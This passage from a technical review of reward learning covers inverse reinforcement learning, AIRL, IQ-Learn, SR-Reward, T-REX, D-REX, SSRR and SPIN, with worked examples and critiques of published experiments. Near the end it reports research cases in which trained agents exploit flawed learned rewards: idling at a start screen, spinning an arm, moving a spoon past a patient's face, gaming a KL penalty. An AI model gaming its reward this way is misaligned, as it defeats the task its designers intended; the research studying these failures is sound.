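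Kwiatkowski and colleagues looked for the cause by generating 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems. Before any training, the shorter pieces for a given problem tended to make its demonstrated answer more probable. An optimiser that compares attempts at the same problem will therefore favour the short ones from the start. This doesn't explain why reasoning recovers on mathematics. The researchers suggest that a long answer may give the model enough room to work things out as it writes, so separate reasoning adds little.

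They tried to prevent the collapse with a stronger KL penalty and with a penalty for short reasoning. Both kept the reasoning longer but made the demonstrated answers less probable. Before starting reinforcement learning, they also trained a model to predict answers after its own reasoning. Its reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but its perplexity only matched SFT's. In the original JEPO experiments, Tang and colleagues did beat SFT on long answers, after training for about ten times as long.

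Perplexity on the demonstrated answer is also a narrow measure of how well a model writes long answers. SFT minimises nearly the same quantity, and a proof can be correct while sharing few words with the demonstrated one. Judges or human readers might rank the rewards differently, particularly if the models that kept their reasoning wrote better proofs of their own.

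## Rewards from inverse reinforcement learning

The log-ratio reward is derived from a finished clone. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts with a candidate reward, predicts how an agent pursuing it would behave, and adjusts the reward until the predicted behaviour matches the demonstrations.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Most later work builds on a formulation by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a path ζ by a list of features f(ζ), such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them, w · f(ζ). If the environment has no randomness, the probability of a path is then

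P(ζ) = exp( w · f(ζ) ) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over every possible path, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path is about 2.7 times as probable as another if its reward is 1 higher, and about 20 times as probable if its reward is 3 higher. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those whose average features match the demonstrations, so it introduces no preferences among paths beyond those needed for the match.

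Training picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The log-probability of a demonstrated path is w · f(ζ) − log Z. Differentiating with respect to the weights and averaging over the demonstrations gives

gradient = average features in the demonstrations − average features predicted by the current reward

If the drivers average 8 miles of motorway per trip and the predicted average under the current reward is 5, training raises the weight on motorways. Training stops when the predicted and observed averages match for every feature. A learner with the predicted behaviour then gets the same average reward as the demonstrator under any reward that is a weighted sum of these features, including the true reward if it has that form.

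Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a map of over 300,000 road segments. They trained on a fifth of the trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The predicted route covered at least 90% of the real one on 53.0% of trips, compared with 46.6% for an earlier IRL method and 43.1% for choosing the fastest route.

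Levine shows that the original method leads to risk-seeking when the environment is random, because it multiplies exp(reward) by the probability that the environment produces the path. Suppose a safe action leads to a state worth 4, while a gamble leads to a state worth 10 with probability 1% and otherwise to one worth 0. The formula values the gamble at log(0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99) = 5.4, more than the safe action's 4, although the gamble's average value is only 0.1. The later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, avoids this by counting only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL.

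### Why the inner loop is costly

The predicted features change whenever the weights change, so every update to the reward requires solving a new planning problem. Listing every path is impractical, since four actions over 20 steps give about a trillion paths. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the end to find the probability of each action in each state, then forwards from the start to predict how often the demonstrator visits each state. The computation for these two passes grows with the number of states and steps instead of the number of paths.

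The calculation is easy to get slightly wrong, even on small problems. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) found that the published algorithms only approximate the gradient when the dynamics are random, and that an exact algorithm learned better rewards.

A robot with continuous joint positions has infinitely many states, so the designer can't compute the predicted features by going through every state. The designer can estimate them by training a policy on the current reward and trying it out, but each update to the reward needs a separate run of reinforcement learning. If one run takes a million steps of practice and the reward needs 200 updates, the total is 200 million steps.

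### When IRL gives back the clone

In the example with three answers, the demonstrator gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the reward can take any value for each answer. The gradient for A's reward is 0.6 minus the predicted probability of A, and the gradients for B and C have the same form, so training stops when the predictions equal the demonstrator's probabilities. The rewards are then ln 0.6 = −0.51, ln 0.3 = −1.20 and ln 0.1 = −2.30, plus any constant shared by all three. These are the clone's log-likelihoods, and a learner trained on them with an entropy bonus at β = 1 reproduces the clone.

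Now suppose the designer allows only one feature, which is 1 for A and B and 0 for C. Its average in the demonstrations is 0.9. With a weight of zero, the model predicts 0.67, so the weight rises until

2eʷ / (2eʷ + 1) = 0.9

This gives eʷ = 4.5 and w = ln 4.5 = 1.50. The policy assigns A and B a probability of 0.45 each and C a probability of 0.10. It produces B, the best answer, more often than the demonstrator did because the reward can't represent the demonstrator's preference for A.

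The improvement depends on choosing the right feature. If A and C share the feature instead, the weight is 0.15 and the learner gives C, the worst answer, more than three times as often as the demonstrator does.

| Rewards allowed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate value for each answer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| One value shared by A and B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| One value shared by A and C | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

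IRL can also outperform cloning by taking the environment's dynamics into account, as *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) shows in a small test. The task has three states and lasts 100 steps, and each correct action earns a reward of 1. The only demonstration goes from the first state to the second, but half the time the learner lands in the third by chance. The clone had no data for the third state and averaged a total reward of about 50. Methods that took the dynamics into account learned the optimal policy, including the action that leads from the third state back to the second.

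With exact optimisation, IRL can differ from cloning only through restrictions on the reward or the dynamics of the environment. A language model's dynamics are trivial, so any benefit from IRL should come from restrictions on the reward.

### Why a reward can help a language model

Swamy and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for preference data, which consist of pairs of better and worse answers. Fitting a reward and then optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, provided that the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of the candidate policies and training finds the exact optimum.

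They also proved that SPIN, which treats each demonstration as the better answer and the model's own answer as the worse one, has the same average update as SFT when the loss is linear. Lowering the probability of the model's own answers in proportion to how often it gives them changes nothing on average, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The theorem doesn't cover the logistic loss in DPO, which Wiliński and colleagues applied to the same kind of pairs.

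In practice, the reward did help. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to write summaries that people prefer. In the direct method, they ran DPO on human comparisons. In the indirect method, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting checkpoint, used it to rank 25 new summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. Both methods used the same hyperparameters. The indirect method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less human data. The reward model also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human comparisons.

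They then tested several explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, GPT-4o, favours the indirect method | compare the two on the training objective instead | the indirect method still did better |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | nearly triple the training set by adding prompts | almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | take all the training summaries from one policy | the reward model still improved on DPO |
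| Judging a summary is simpler than writing one | use tasks where judging is no simpler | the gap almost disappeared |

In the last test, they cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing one almost as simple as judging one. The reward model then added at most about one percentage point. In a second version, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written reference in the same order. A judge has to know the reference to apply this score, and could therefore simply write it out. The reward model gave no improvement here, but another pass of ordinary DPO still helped slightly, so the policy had not reached the best possible score.

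The reward model had almost the same network as the policy, so the designer imposed no restriction on it. Swamy and colleagues suggest that training imposes one anyway, because neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out the best summary about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

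This explanation fits the three-answer example, except that a preference for simplicity replaces the hand-chosen feature. The experiments are only indirect evidence about demonstrations, though, because people had labelled some summaries as worse. An IRL method given only good answers has to compare them with the learner's own attempts.

### AIRL

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) avoids the inner loop by alternating small updates to the reward and the policy, as GAIL does. But its discriminator has a fixed structure:

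D = exp( f(s, a) ) / ( exp( f(s, a) ) + π(a | s) )

Here f is a neural network and π is the learner's current policy. The learner's reward is the logit of D, log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the learner maximises f plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum-entropy IRL.

When the learner matches the demonstrator, the discriminator D is 0.5 everywhere. In GAIL, D then carries no information about the task, but in AIRL, D can only be 0.5 if exp(f) equals π. The network f therefore outputs the log-probabilities of the demonstrator's actions, so an unrestricted AIRL also returns the clone's log-likelihoods.

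Over many steps, a reward of this kind scores each action by how good it was under the original dynamics. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore splits f into a reward term g and a shaping term built from a second network, h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The intention is for h to absorb the shaping and for g to keep only the reward. The paper proves that, at the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the value of the state plus a constant. The proof needs several assumptions:

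- The true reward depends only on the state. A reward that charges a robot for the energy its motors use depends on the action, so it doesn't qualify.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The demonstrator maximises the true reward plus an entropy bonus.
- The dynamics are "decomposable", which means that a sum of one function of the current state and another of the next state can be split in only one way, apart from a constant.

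The last condition fails on a chessboard where every move takes the piece to a square of the other colour. Adding 1 to the first function on black squares and subtracting 1 from the second on white squares leaves their sum unchanged for every legal move. Allowing the piece to stay where it is rules out such changes. The condition also fails for text generation because each partial text has only one predecessor. The recovery theorem therefore doesn't apply to language models.

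In small random environments with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward. It imitated about as well as GAIL on standard movement tasks, and did better than GAIL only when the dynamics changed after training.

### IQ-Learn

AIRL still trains two networks against each other. Garg and colleagues proposed IQ-Learn, which needs only one function, Q(s, a), the total reward and entropy bonus that follow from an action. With β = 1, the best policy for a given Q is proportional to exp(Q), and the value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions. The reward for a step is whatever part of Q the next state's value doesn't explain:

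r(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

Suppose an action has a Q value of 2 and leads to a state with two actions, whose Q values are 1 and 0. That state has a value of log(e + 1) = 1.31, so with γ = 0.99 the reward for the step is 2 − 0.99 × 1.31 = 0.70.

Training adjusts Q to raise the rewards of demonstrated steps and lower the value of the starting states. It also penalises squared rewards to keep them from growing without limit. In a task with a single decision, the objective without the penalty is Q for the demonstrated action minus log Σ exp(Q), which is the log-likelihood that cloning maximises. IQ-Learn can therefore differ from cloning only through the penalty, which restricts the reward, and through the dynamics. With continuous actions, the sum over actions is hard to compute, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy to approximate the best one.

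Garg and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true rewards on Hopper, the one-legged robot, after training on ten demonstrations. The correlation between an episode's total learned reward and its total true reward was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL, and 0.72 for SQIL, which gives the learner a reward of 1 for demonstrated steps and 0 for its own. On other tasks, IQ-Learn's correlations ranged from 0.99 on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, to 0.67 on the video game Pong.

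A correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it sounds. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so longer episodes tend to earn more true reward. Suppose three episodes last 100, 500 and 1,000 steps and earn about 3 points of true reward per step. A constant learned reward of 1 per step would then have a correlation of almost 1 with the true reward. Yet Kostrikov and colleagues showed that a learner trained on such a reward falls far short of the demonstrator on Hopper.

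Episode totals also hide shaping, because the shaping terms nearly cancel when summed. Two rewards can therefore have almost the same totals even if one would mislead a learner once the dynamics changed. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics and can't simply be reused elsewhere. Correlation also doesn't test the reward on behaviour outside the measured episodes, and a new learner optimising the reward may find such behaviour. Correlations for individual steps, and for episodes of equal length, would be more informative.

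### SR-Reward and other recent methods

Several recent methods also avoid training a reward against the learner. NEAR, from 2025, uses an energy-based reward, and CSIL++, from 2026, takes its reward from a frozen clone. SR-Reward, which Azad and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead uses the successor representation, a running count of the features that follow an action in the demonstrations:

M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ × average of M(s′, a′)

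φ(s, a) is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and s′ and a′ are the demonstrator's next state and action. M is therefore a list of discounted totals, and the reward is its length as a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The network needs only the demonstrations and noisy copies of them, so the reward doesn't depend on the learner.

M(s, a) counts what follows an action, so the formula doesn't quite support Azad and colleagues' interpretation of the reward as a measure of how often the demonstrator visited a state and took an action there. In the three-answer example, if each answer has its own feature and the run then ends, M has the same length for A, B and C, so an exact version would give all three the same reward. In practice, training on noisy copies lowers the scores of unfamiliar behaviour, so SR-Reward may work more like RED's support-based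 rewards than like IRL.

Azad and colleagues trained SparseQL, an algorithm for reinforcement learning from fixed datasets, on either SR-Reward or the true reward, with no practice in the environment. The table gives average scores over five seeds on tasks with a robot hand and a robot arm. On the first four tasks, 100 is the reference score for an expert. The datasets for the last three contained no true rewards.

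| Task | Cloning | True reward | SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 76.9 | 78.3 | 104.1 |
| Hammer | 114.3 | 71.3 | 117.2 |
| Pen | 105.0 | 108.8 | 105.0 |
| Relocate | 93.2 | 80.7 | 90.9 |
| Pick up a cube | 91.8 | – | 96.7 |
| Stack cubes | 51.4 | – | 71.0 |
| Turn a tap | 20.3 | – | 51.6 |

SR-Reward's clearest gains over cloning were on the last two tasks, although the standard deviation for stacking cubes was 18.4 points. On four movement tasks, the two methods were within about four points of each other.

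SR-Reward's similarity to the true reward is less impressive than it looks. On the hammer task, training on the true reward scored 43 points lower than cloning, so the true reward does not set an upper limit on performance in this setup. An algorithm that learns only from expert data and stays close to it may also do well with almost any reward. The paper does not test this by training SparseQL on a constant reward. It also does not compare SR-Reward with any other IRL method, and it used the true reward to pick the best checkpoint from each run.

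### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The simplest assumption about demonstrators in IRL is that they always act optimally. In the three-answer example, the demonstrator sometimes gives each answer, so under this assumption all three must be equally good. A few bad answers are enough to make the method assign C and B the same reward.

Another common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). Here Q is the total reward that would follow if every later action were optimal, and the temperature β sets how often the demonstrator errs. If the true β is 2 but the designer assumes 1, the inferred gap between answers A and B is 0.69 instead of 1.39. Every gap shrinks by half, but the order of the answers stays the same. Skalse and Abate proved the general result that a wrong temperature still leaves all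 policies in the right order.

The optimality assumption tolerates essentially no error of this kind. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ranks Boltzmann rationality as the most robust assumption, followed by maximum causal entropy and then optimality. A more robust model can still be less accurate. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. A model that applies Boltzmann choice at each junction gives the separate route a 50% probability and the other two 25% each, whereas maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a third. On the taxi data, the junction-by-junction model matched at least 90% of the route on 50.4% of trips, compared with 53.0% for maximum entropy.

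Both models treat mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person on a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person plans at most four steps ahead, so they see only the bottom reward and walk to it. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Some irrational behaviour made the reward easier to infer when the algorithm had the right model of it.

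Demonstrators may also still be learning the task. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) simulated such demonstrators in a grid world. An algorithm that assumed a fixed policy did poorly on early demonstrations and improved as the demonstrator's behaviour settled. An algorithm with a rough model of the learning usually did better, even when it used the wrong value for how the demonstrator assigns credit to earlier steps. Only the most inaccurate values did as badly as assuming no learning.

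These examples suggest that an approximate model can be good enough, but there is no general guarantee. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

The harm depends on how the designer uses the reward. With an unrestricted reward and the same entropy bonus, the learner reproduces the short-sighted person's behaviour in the original grid, as a clone would. If the designer moves the rewards or weakens the entropy bonus, the learner treats the person's mistake as a preference and pursues it more consistently than the person did.

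## Rewards from ranked demonstrations

An inverse reinforcement learning method has to make assumptions about how the demonstrator errs. Rankings can replace part of those assumptions. If someone has ranked the demonstrations from worst to best, a learner can look for what distinguishes the better ones and may then pursue that quality further than any demonstrator did.

### How T-REX works

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, short for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX trains a reward network on pairs of ranked demonstrations, freezes it, and then trains a policy on it by ordinary reinforcement learning. If R_i and R_j are the total rewards the network gives to demonstrations i and j, the predicted probability that j ranks higher is

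P(j above i) = exp(R_j) / ( exp(R_i) + exp(R_j) )

The loss is −log of the probability given to the correct order, averaged over pairs. For one pair, it is 0.69 when the two totals are equal and 0.13 when the better demonstration leads by 2. Any strict ranking therefore counts against the all-zero reward, which fits unranked demonstrations perfectly but gives every demonstration the same total. Rankings of complete runs from the same starting state can't remove the ambiguity due to shaping, because shaping changes both totals by the same amount.

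In the example with three answers, suppose judges prefer B to A in 60% of comparisons and A to C in 90%. The loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal these shares, so B's reward is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher than A's, and A's is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 higher than C's. B gets the highest reward, although the demonstrator prefers A. A learner with an entropy bonus at β = 1 then gives B 57% of the time, A 38% and C 4%.

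These gaps reflect how consistently the judges agree, which may differ from how much better one answer is than another. If the ranking never contradicts itself, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so only the limits of the network and its training stop the gaps from growing.

The loss does not guarantee that the reward will be right beyond the best demonstration. Suppose three robots run 1, 2 and 4 metres. A reward proportional to distance fits the ranking and scores a 10-metre run above all three, but a reward that stops rising at 4 metres fits the ranking equally well. Whether the learner surpasses the demonstrations depends on which of these functions the network happens to learn.

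### The T-REX experiments

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated movement tasks and eight Atari games. They took demonstrations from partly trained PPO agents and ranked them by true reward. Each game had only 12 demonstrations, so for most games the researchers cut them into 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. The snippet from the better run never started earlier than the one from the worse run, which avoided comparing the opening of a good game with the end of a bad one.

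The baselines were GAIL and behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which infers the demonstrator's actions from changes in the state. The table gives true scores for the best of three seeds, averaged over 30 episodes. For the fourth column, crowd workers ranked the demonstrations by watching videos.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, human rankings | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
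| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven games when trained on the true rankings and on five when trained on crowd workers' rankings. The workers' rankings agreed with the true order on 59% to 88% of the pairs that had a majority verdict, depending on the game. Agreement was lowest on Enduro, where T-REX learned nothing useful from the workers' rankings.

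On the movement tasks, Brown and colleagues averaged five PPO runs instead of choosing the best. With the poorest demonstrations on HalfCheetah, the best demonstration covered a distance of 12.5, while GAIL reached 7.4 and T-REX reached 46.9. Ranking the demonstrations by when the PPO agent produced them, without using the true reward, gave 51.4. But on the four-legged Ant with better demonstrations, T-REX reached only 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration and 26.6 for BCO.

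### Was the comparison fair?

T-REX used rankings, which GAIL and BCO can't use. Brown and colleagues partly compensated by giving GAIL ten runs from the best demonstrator on each game, including the actions. They also tried cloning only the top-ranked demonstrations, but this did no better than cloning all of them. Since GAIL and BCO are designed to match the demonstrations, neither had much chance of reaching 587 on Enduro from demonstrations that scored at most 84. The results show that rankings contain information about how to improve. Showing that T-REX makes the best use of that information would require a baseline that also learns from rankings.

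T-REX had another advantage in the movement experiments because its reward included the simulator's penalty for large motor forces, which is part of the true reward. The penalty alone didn't make the robots run, so the ranked demonstrations were still necessary.

Reporting the best of three seeds can also change which of two methods ranks higher. Suppose one method averages 500 with a standard deviation of 300 between seeds, and another averages 600 with a standard deviation of 50. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of three will average about 754 for the first and 642 for the second, so the less reliable method appears better. Seed selection probably doesn't explain the result on Enduro, but it could explain the small lead on Seaquest (747 to 600).

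### Ranking as a kind of discriminator

The same loss can rank one source of behaviour above another without anyone judging quality. Suppose a program draws one answer from the demonstrator and one from the learner, and always labels the demonstrated answer as better. If E and L again stand for the demonstrator's and the learner's probabilities, then for two answers x and y in unknown order, the probability that x is the demonstrated one is

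E(x)L(y) / ( E(x)L(y) + E(y)L(x) )

Dividing the top and bottom by L(x)L(y) gives the same form as T-REX's prediction, with exp(R) equal to E / L. The best possible reward is therefore ln(E / L), which is the logit reward of an ideal discriminator, plus a constant that can matter when episodes vary in length.

In the three-answer example, 18% of the pairs put a demonstrated A above the learner's B, and 6% put a demonstrated B above the learner's A. The ratio is 3 to 1, so A's reward is ln 3 = 1.10 higher than B's. Answers are labeled by where they came from, so the learner's best answers usually lose. The table compares three ways of making the pairs, with a constant chosen for each row.

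| Pairs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges compare the answers' quality | 0 | 0.41 | −2.20 |
| Demonstrations above the learner's answers | 1.10 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Clone's answers above a noisier clone's | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.77 |

### Rankings made by adding noise

The last row is based on D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), which Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) proposed in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. D-REX clones the demonstrator and then runs the clone with increasing amounts of noise, replacing some of its actions with random ones. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, so no person has to rank them, and trains a T-REX reward on the ranked runs.

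If the noisy clone picks uniformly at random half the time, it gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.467, 0.317 and 0.217. The reward for A is then ln(0.6 / 0.467) = 0.25. Noise makes A less common and the other two answers more common, so automatic ranking keeps the demonstrator's preference for A over B. This reward is the log-ratio reward from cloning, with the noisy clone as the reference policy.

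D-REX can still surpass a demonstrator over many steps. If noise makes a robot run more slowly, a reward for speed explains the ranking, and a learner that optimises it may run faster than the demonstrator. The D-REX paper proves that the learner will surpass the demonstrator if the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible policy exceeds an error term for the learned policy plus 2ε / (1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the reward of any state. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 2. The guarantee therefore tolerates larger reward errors when the demonstrator is weaker.

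The experiments used one demonstration for each movement task and ten for each game. The table again shows the best of three seeds, averaged over 20 episodes. The fourth column is a control that gives a constant reward of +1 per step and was run only on the games.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Constant reward | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | – | 944 | 2,700 |
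| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | – | −116 | 85 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 | 1,269 | 1,778 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 | 83 | 62 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 | 8.6 | −3.4 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 | 1,014 | 738 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 | 530 | 554 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 | 427 | 365 |

All the methods used the same demonstrations here, so the comparison is fairer than T-REX's. D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. But the constant reward also did so on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, where staying alive clearly helps the score a lot. D-REX's results on Enduro and Seaquest, where the constant reward failed, are better evidence that it learned something about the task. GAIL's win on Hopper may also be partly due to a survival bonus, since its reward, −ln(1 − D), is always positive.

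GAIL scored 738 on Q*bert in these experiments and 0 in the T-REX experiments, though the demonstrations were of similar quality. Because GAIL's scores are so unstable, the exact size of either method's lead over it means little.

Brown and colleagues also had to add some knowledge of the games. Without it, the learned reward was sometimes slightly positive for waiting, and the learner would stay at the start screen to accumulate it. They fixed this by adding runs in which the player does nothing and ranking them last.

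### When noise is a poor guide to quality

D-REX assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. If a demonstrator gave the worst answer, C, 60% of the time, random noise would improve the average answer, yet D-REX would still give C the highest reward. A milder version occurred on Breakout, where a clone without noise could lose the ball and never press the button to launch another. A few random actions helped, so the D-REX experiments on the games always included some noise. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also warns that in more complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases.

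*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) addresses a different weakness, which is that D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores their size. The paper proves that if three runs have different noise levels and the rewards of the best and worst are fixed, the loss is lowest when the middle run's reward is exactly halfway between them, whether its noise is 1% or 50%. The proof assumes that each run's reward can vary freely. In practice, a network trained on many runs per level could not easily separate 1% noise from none, so the distortion should be smaller.

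SSRR first trains AIRL on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against noise. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that each run's total reward matches the curve's value at that run's noise level. On ten tasks with known rewards, such curves explained 99.6% of the variation in average performance, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

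A better curve doesn't change the order of the answers in the three-answer example. If the training data contain equal numbers of answers from the clone and its half-random version, the clone produced 56% of the As, 49% of the Bs and 32% of the Cs, so SSRR also gives A the highest reward.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version of AIRL with noise in its policy, called Noisy-AIRL, to make the rough reward more reliable. The table gives the correlation between the final reward and the true reward, averaged over five datasets. In each pair of columns, both methods learned from the same noisy runs.

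| Task | D-REX, clone's runs | SSRR, clone's runs | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL's runs | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

The two methods are nearly equal on the clone's runs. Most of SSRR's advantage on Hopper comes from the better data, while on Ant it depends on both the data and the fitted curve. Policies trained on SSRR's reward scored 2,853, 3,298 and 3,944 on the three tasks, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. For both methods, Chen and colleagues again used the true reward for selection, training the policy on whichever of five rewards correlated best with it. But they prevented episodes from ending early on Hopper and Ant, so differences in episode length could not inflate the correlations.

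More recent work uses additional information to make the automatic rankings more reliable. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) trained simulated boats to play capture-the-flag and removed any pair in which the noisier run had the better score or result. They also compared whole games, since a snippet of attacking is hard to rank against a snippet of defending. The snippet rule in T-REX and D-REX favours rewards that only rise during a run, which doesn't suit a game where a player's position can get worse.

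### SPIN and DPO with demonstrations

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) ranks demonstrations above a language model's own answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The reward for an answer is λ times the log-ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's, so SPIN doesn't train a separate reward network. It uses the same logistic loss as T-REX. After each round, the new model replaces the old one and writes fresh answers.

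One round of SPIN is the same as DPO on pairs that each contain a demonstration and the model's own answer, with the current model as the reference. DPO normally learns from judgements of quality, but these pairs only show which answer is the demonstration. SPIN is therefore closer to GAIL than to T-REX, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes it as adversarial imitation.

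If training finds the exact optimum, the new model is

new(y) proportional to old(y) · ( E(y) / old(y) )^(1/λ)

With λ = 1, the learner in the three-answer example matches the demonstrator in one step, as it did with the logit reward and a KL penalty. With λ = 2, it moves about halfway, to probabilities of 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. With λ = 0.5, it overshoots to 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01, and the next round returns it to where it started, so it cycles forever. A larger λ makes training more stable, but training can only settle at the demonstrator's probabilities. The SPIN paper acknowledges that this limits performance.

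The experiments started from a version of Mistral-7B that had already undergone SFT on 200,000 dialogues written by OpenAI models. SPIN reused 50,000 of the prompts over four rounds. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. Two further passes of SFT over the full dataset added less than one point. SPIN therefore raised the score more than extra SFT on the same demonstrations did, although Swamy and colleagues proved that the two would be equivalent on average with a linear loss.

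Chen and colleagues also compared SPIN with a model trained by DPO on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. SPIN matched that model after one round and outperformed it after two. The two models were trained on different prompts and answers, and for different numbers of rounds, so this doesn't show that demonstrations make better training pairs than judged comparisons.

Later papers report that SPIN can be unstable. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) notes that when the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two log-ratios cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. *SPACE* (2025) instead classifies each answer separately as a demonstration or the model's own, which also determines the constant that pairs leave undetermined.

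### Accurate rankings and bad behaviour

A reward network can rank new runs almost perfectly and still be useless for training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They added different amounts of noise to an expert policy, ranked the resulting runs by the true reward, and trained a reward network on 52,326 pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with three seeds each.

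| Task | Ranking accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward gave the failing policies higher totals than it gave the successful ones, so the reinforcement learning had worked and the reward was wrong. In the training data for the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed distance, which is negative behind the mouth, when it should have rewarded a distance near zero. The robot then moved the spoon past the patient's face towards the back of the head. This is an example of causal confusion, in which a network relies on a feature that accompanies success in the training data but doesn't cause it.

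In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly more common in high-reward states, so the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing the irrelevant inputs helped a lot. It didn't help in the feeding task because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward needs. Random errors in the rankings made the policies much worse, but accuracy on new pairs stayed high. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the learner for straying from the reward's training data, using a discriminator to estimate the KL divergence, but the learner exploited the penalty too and did even worse.

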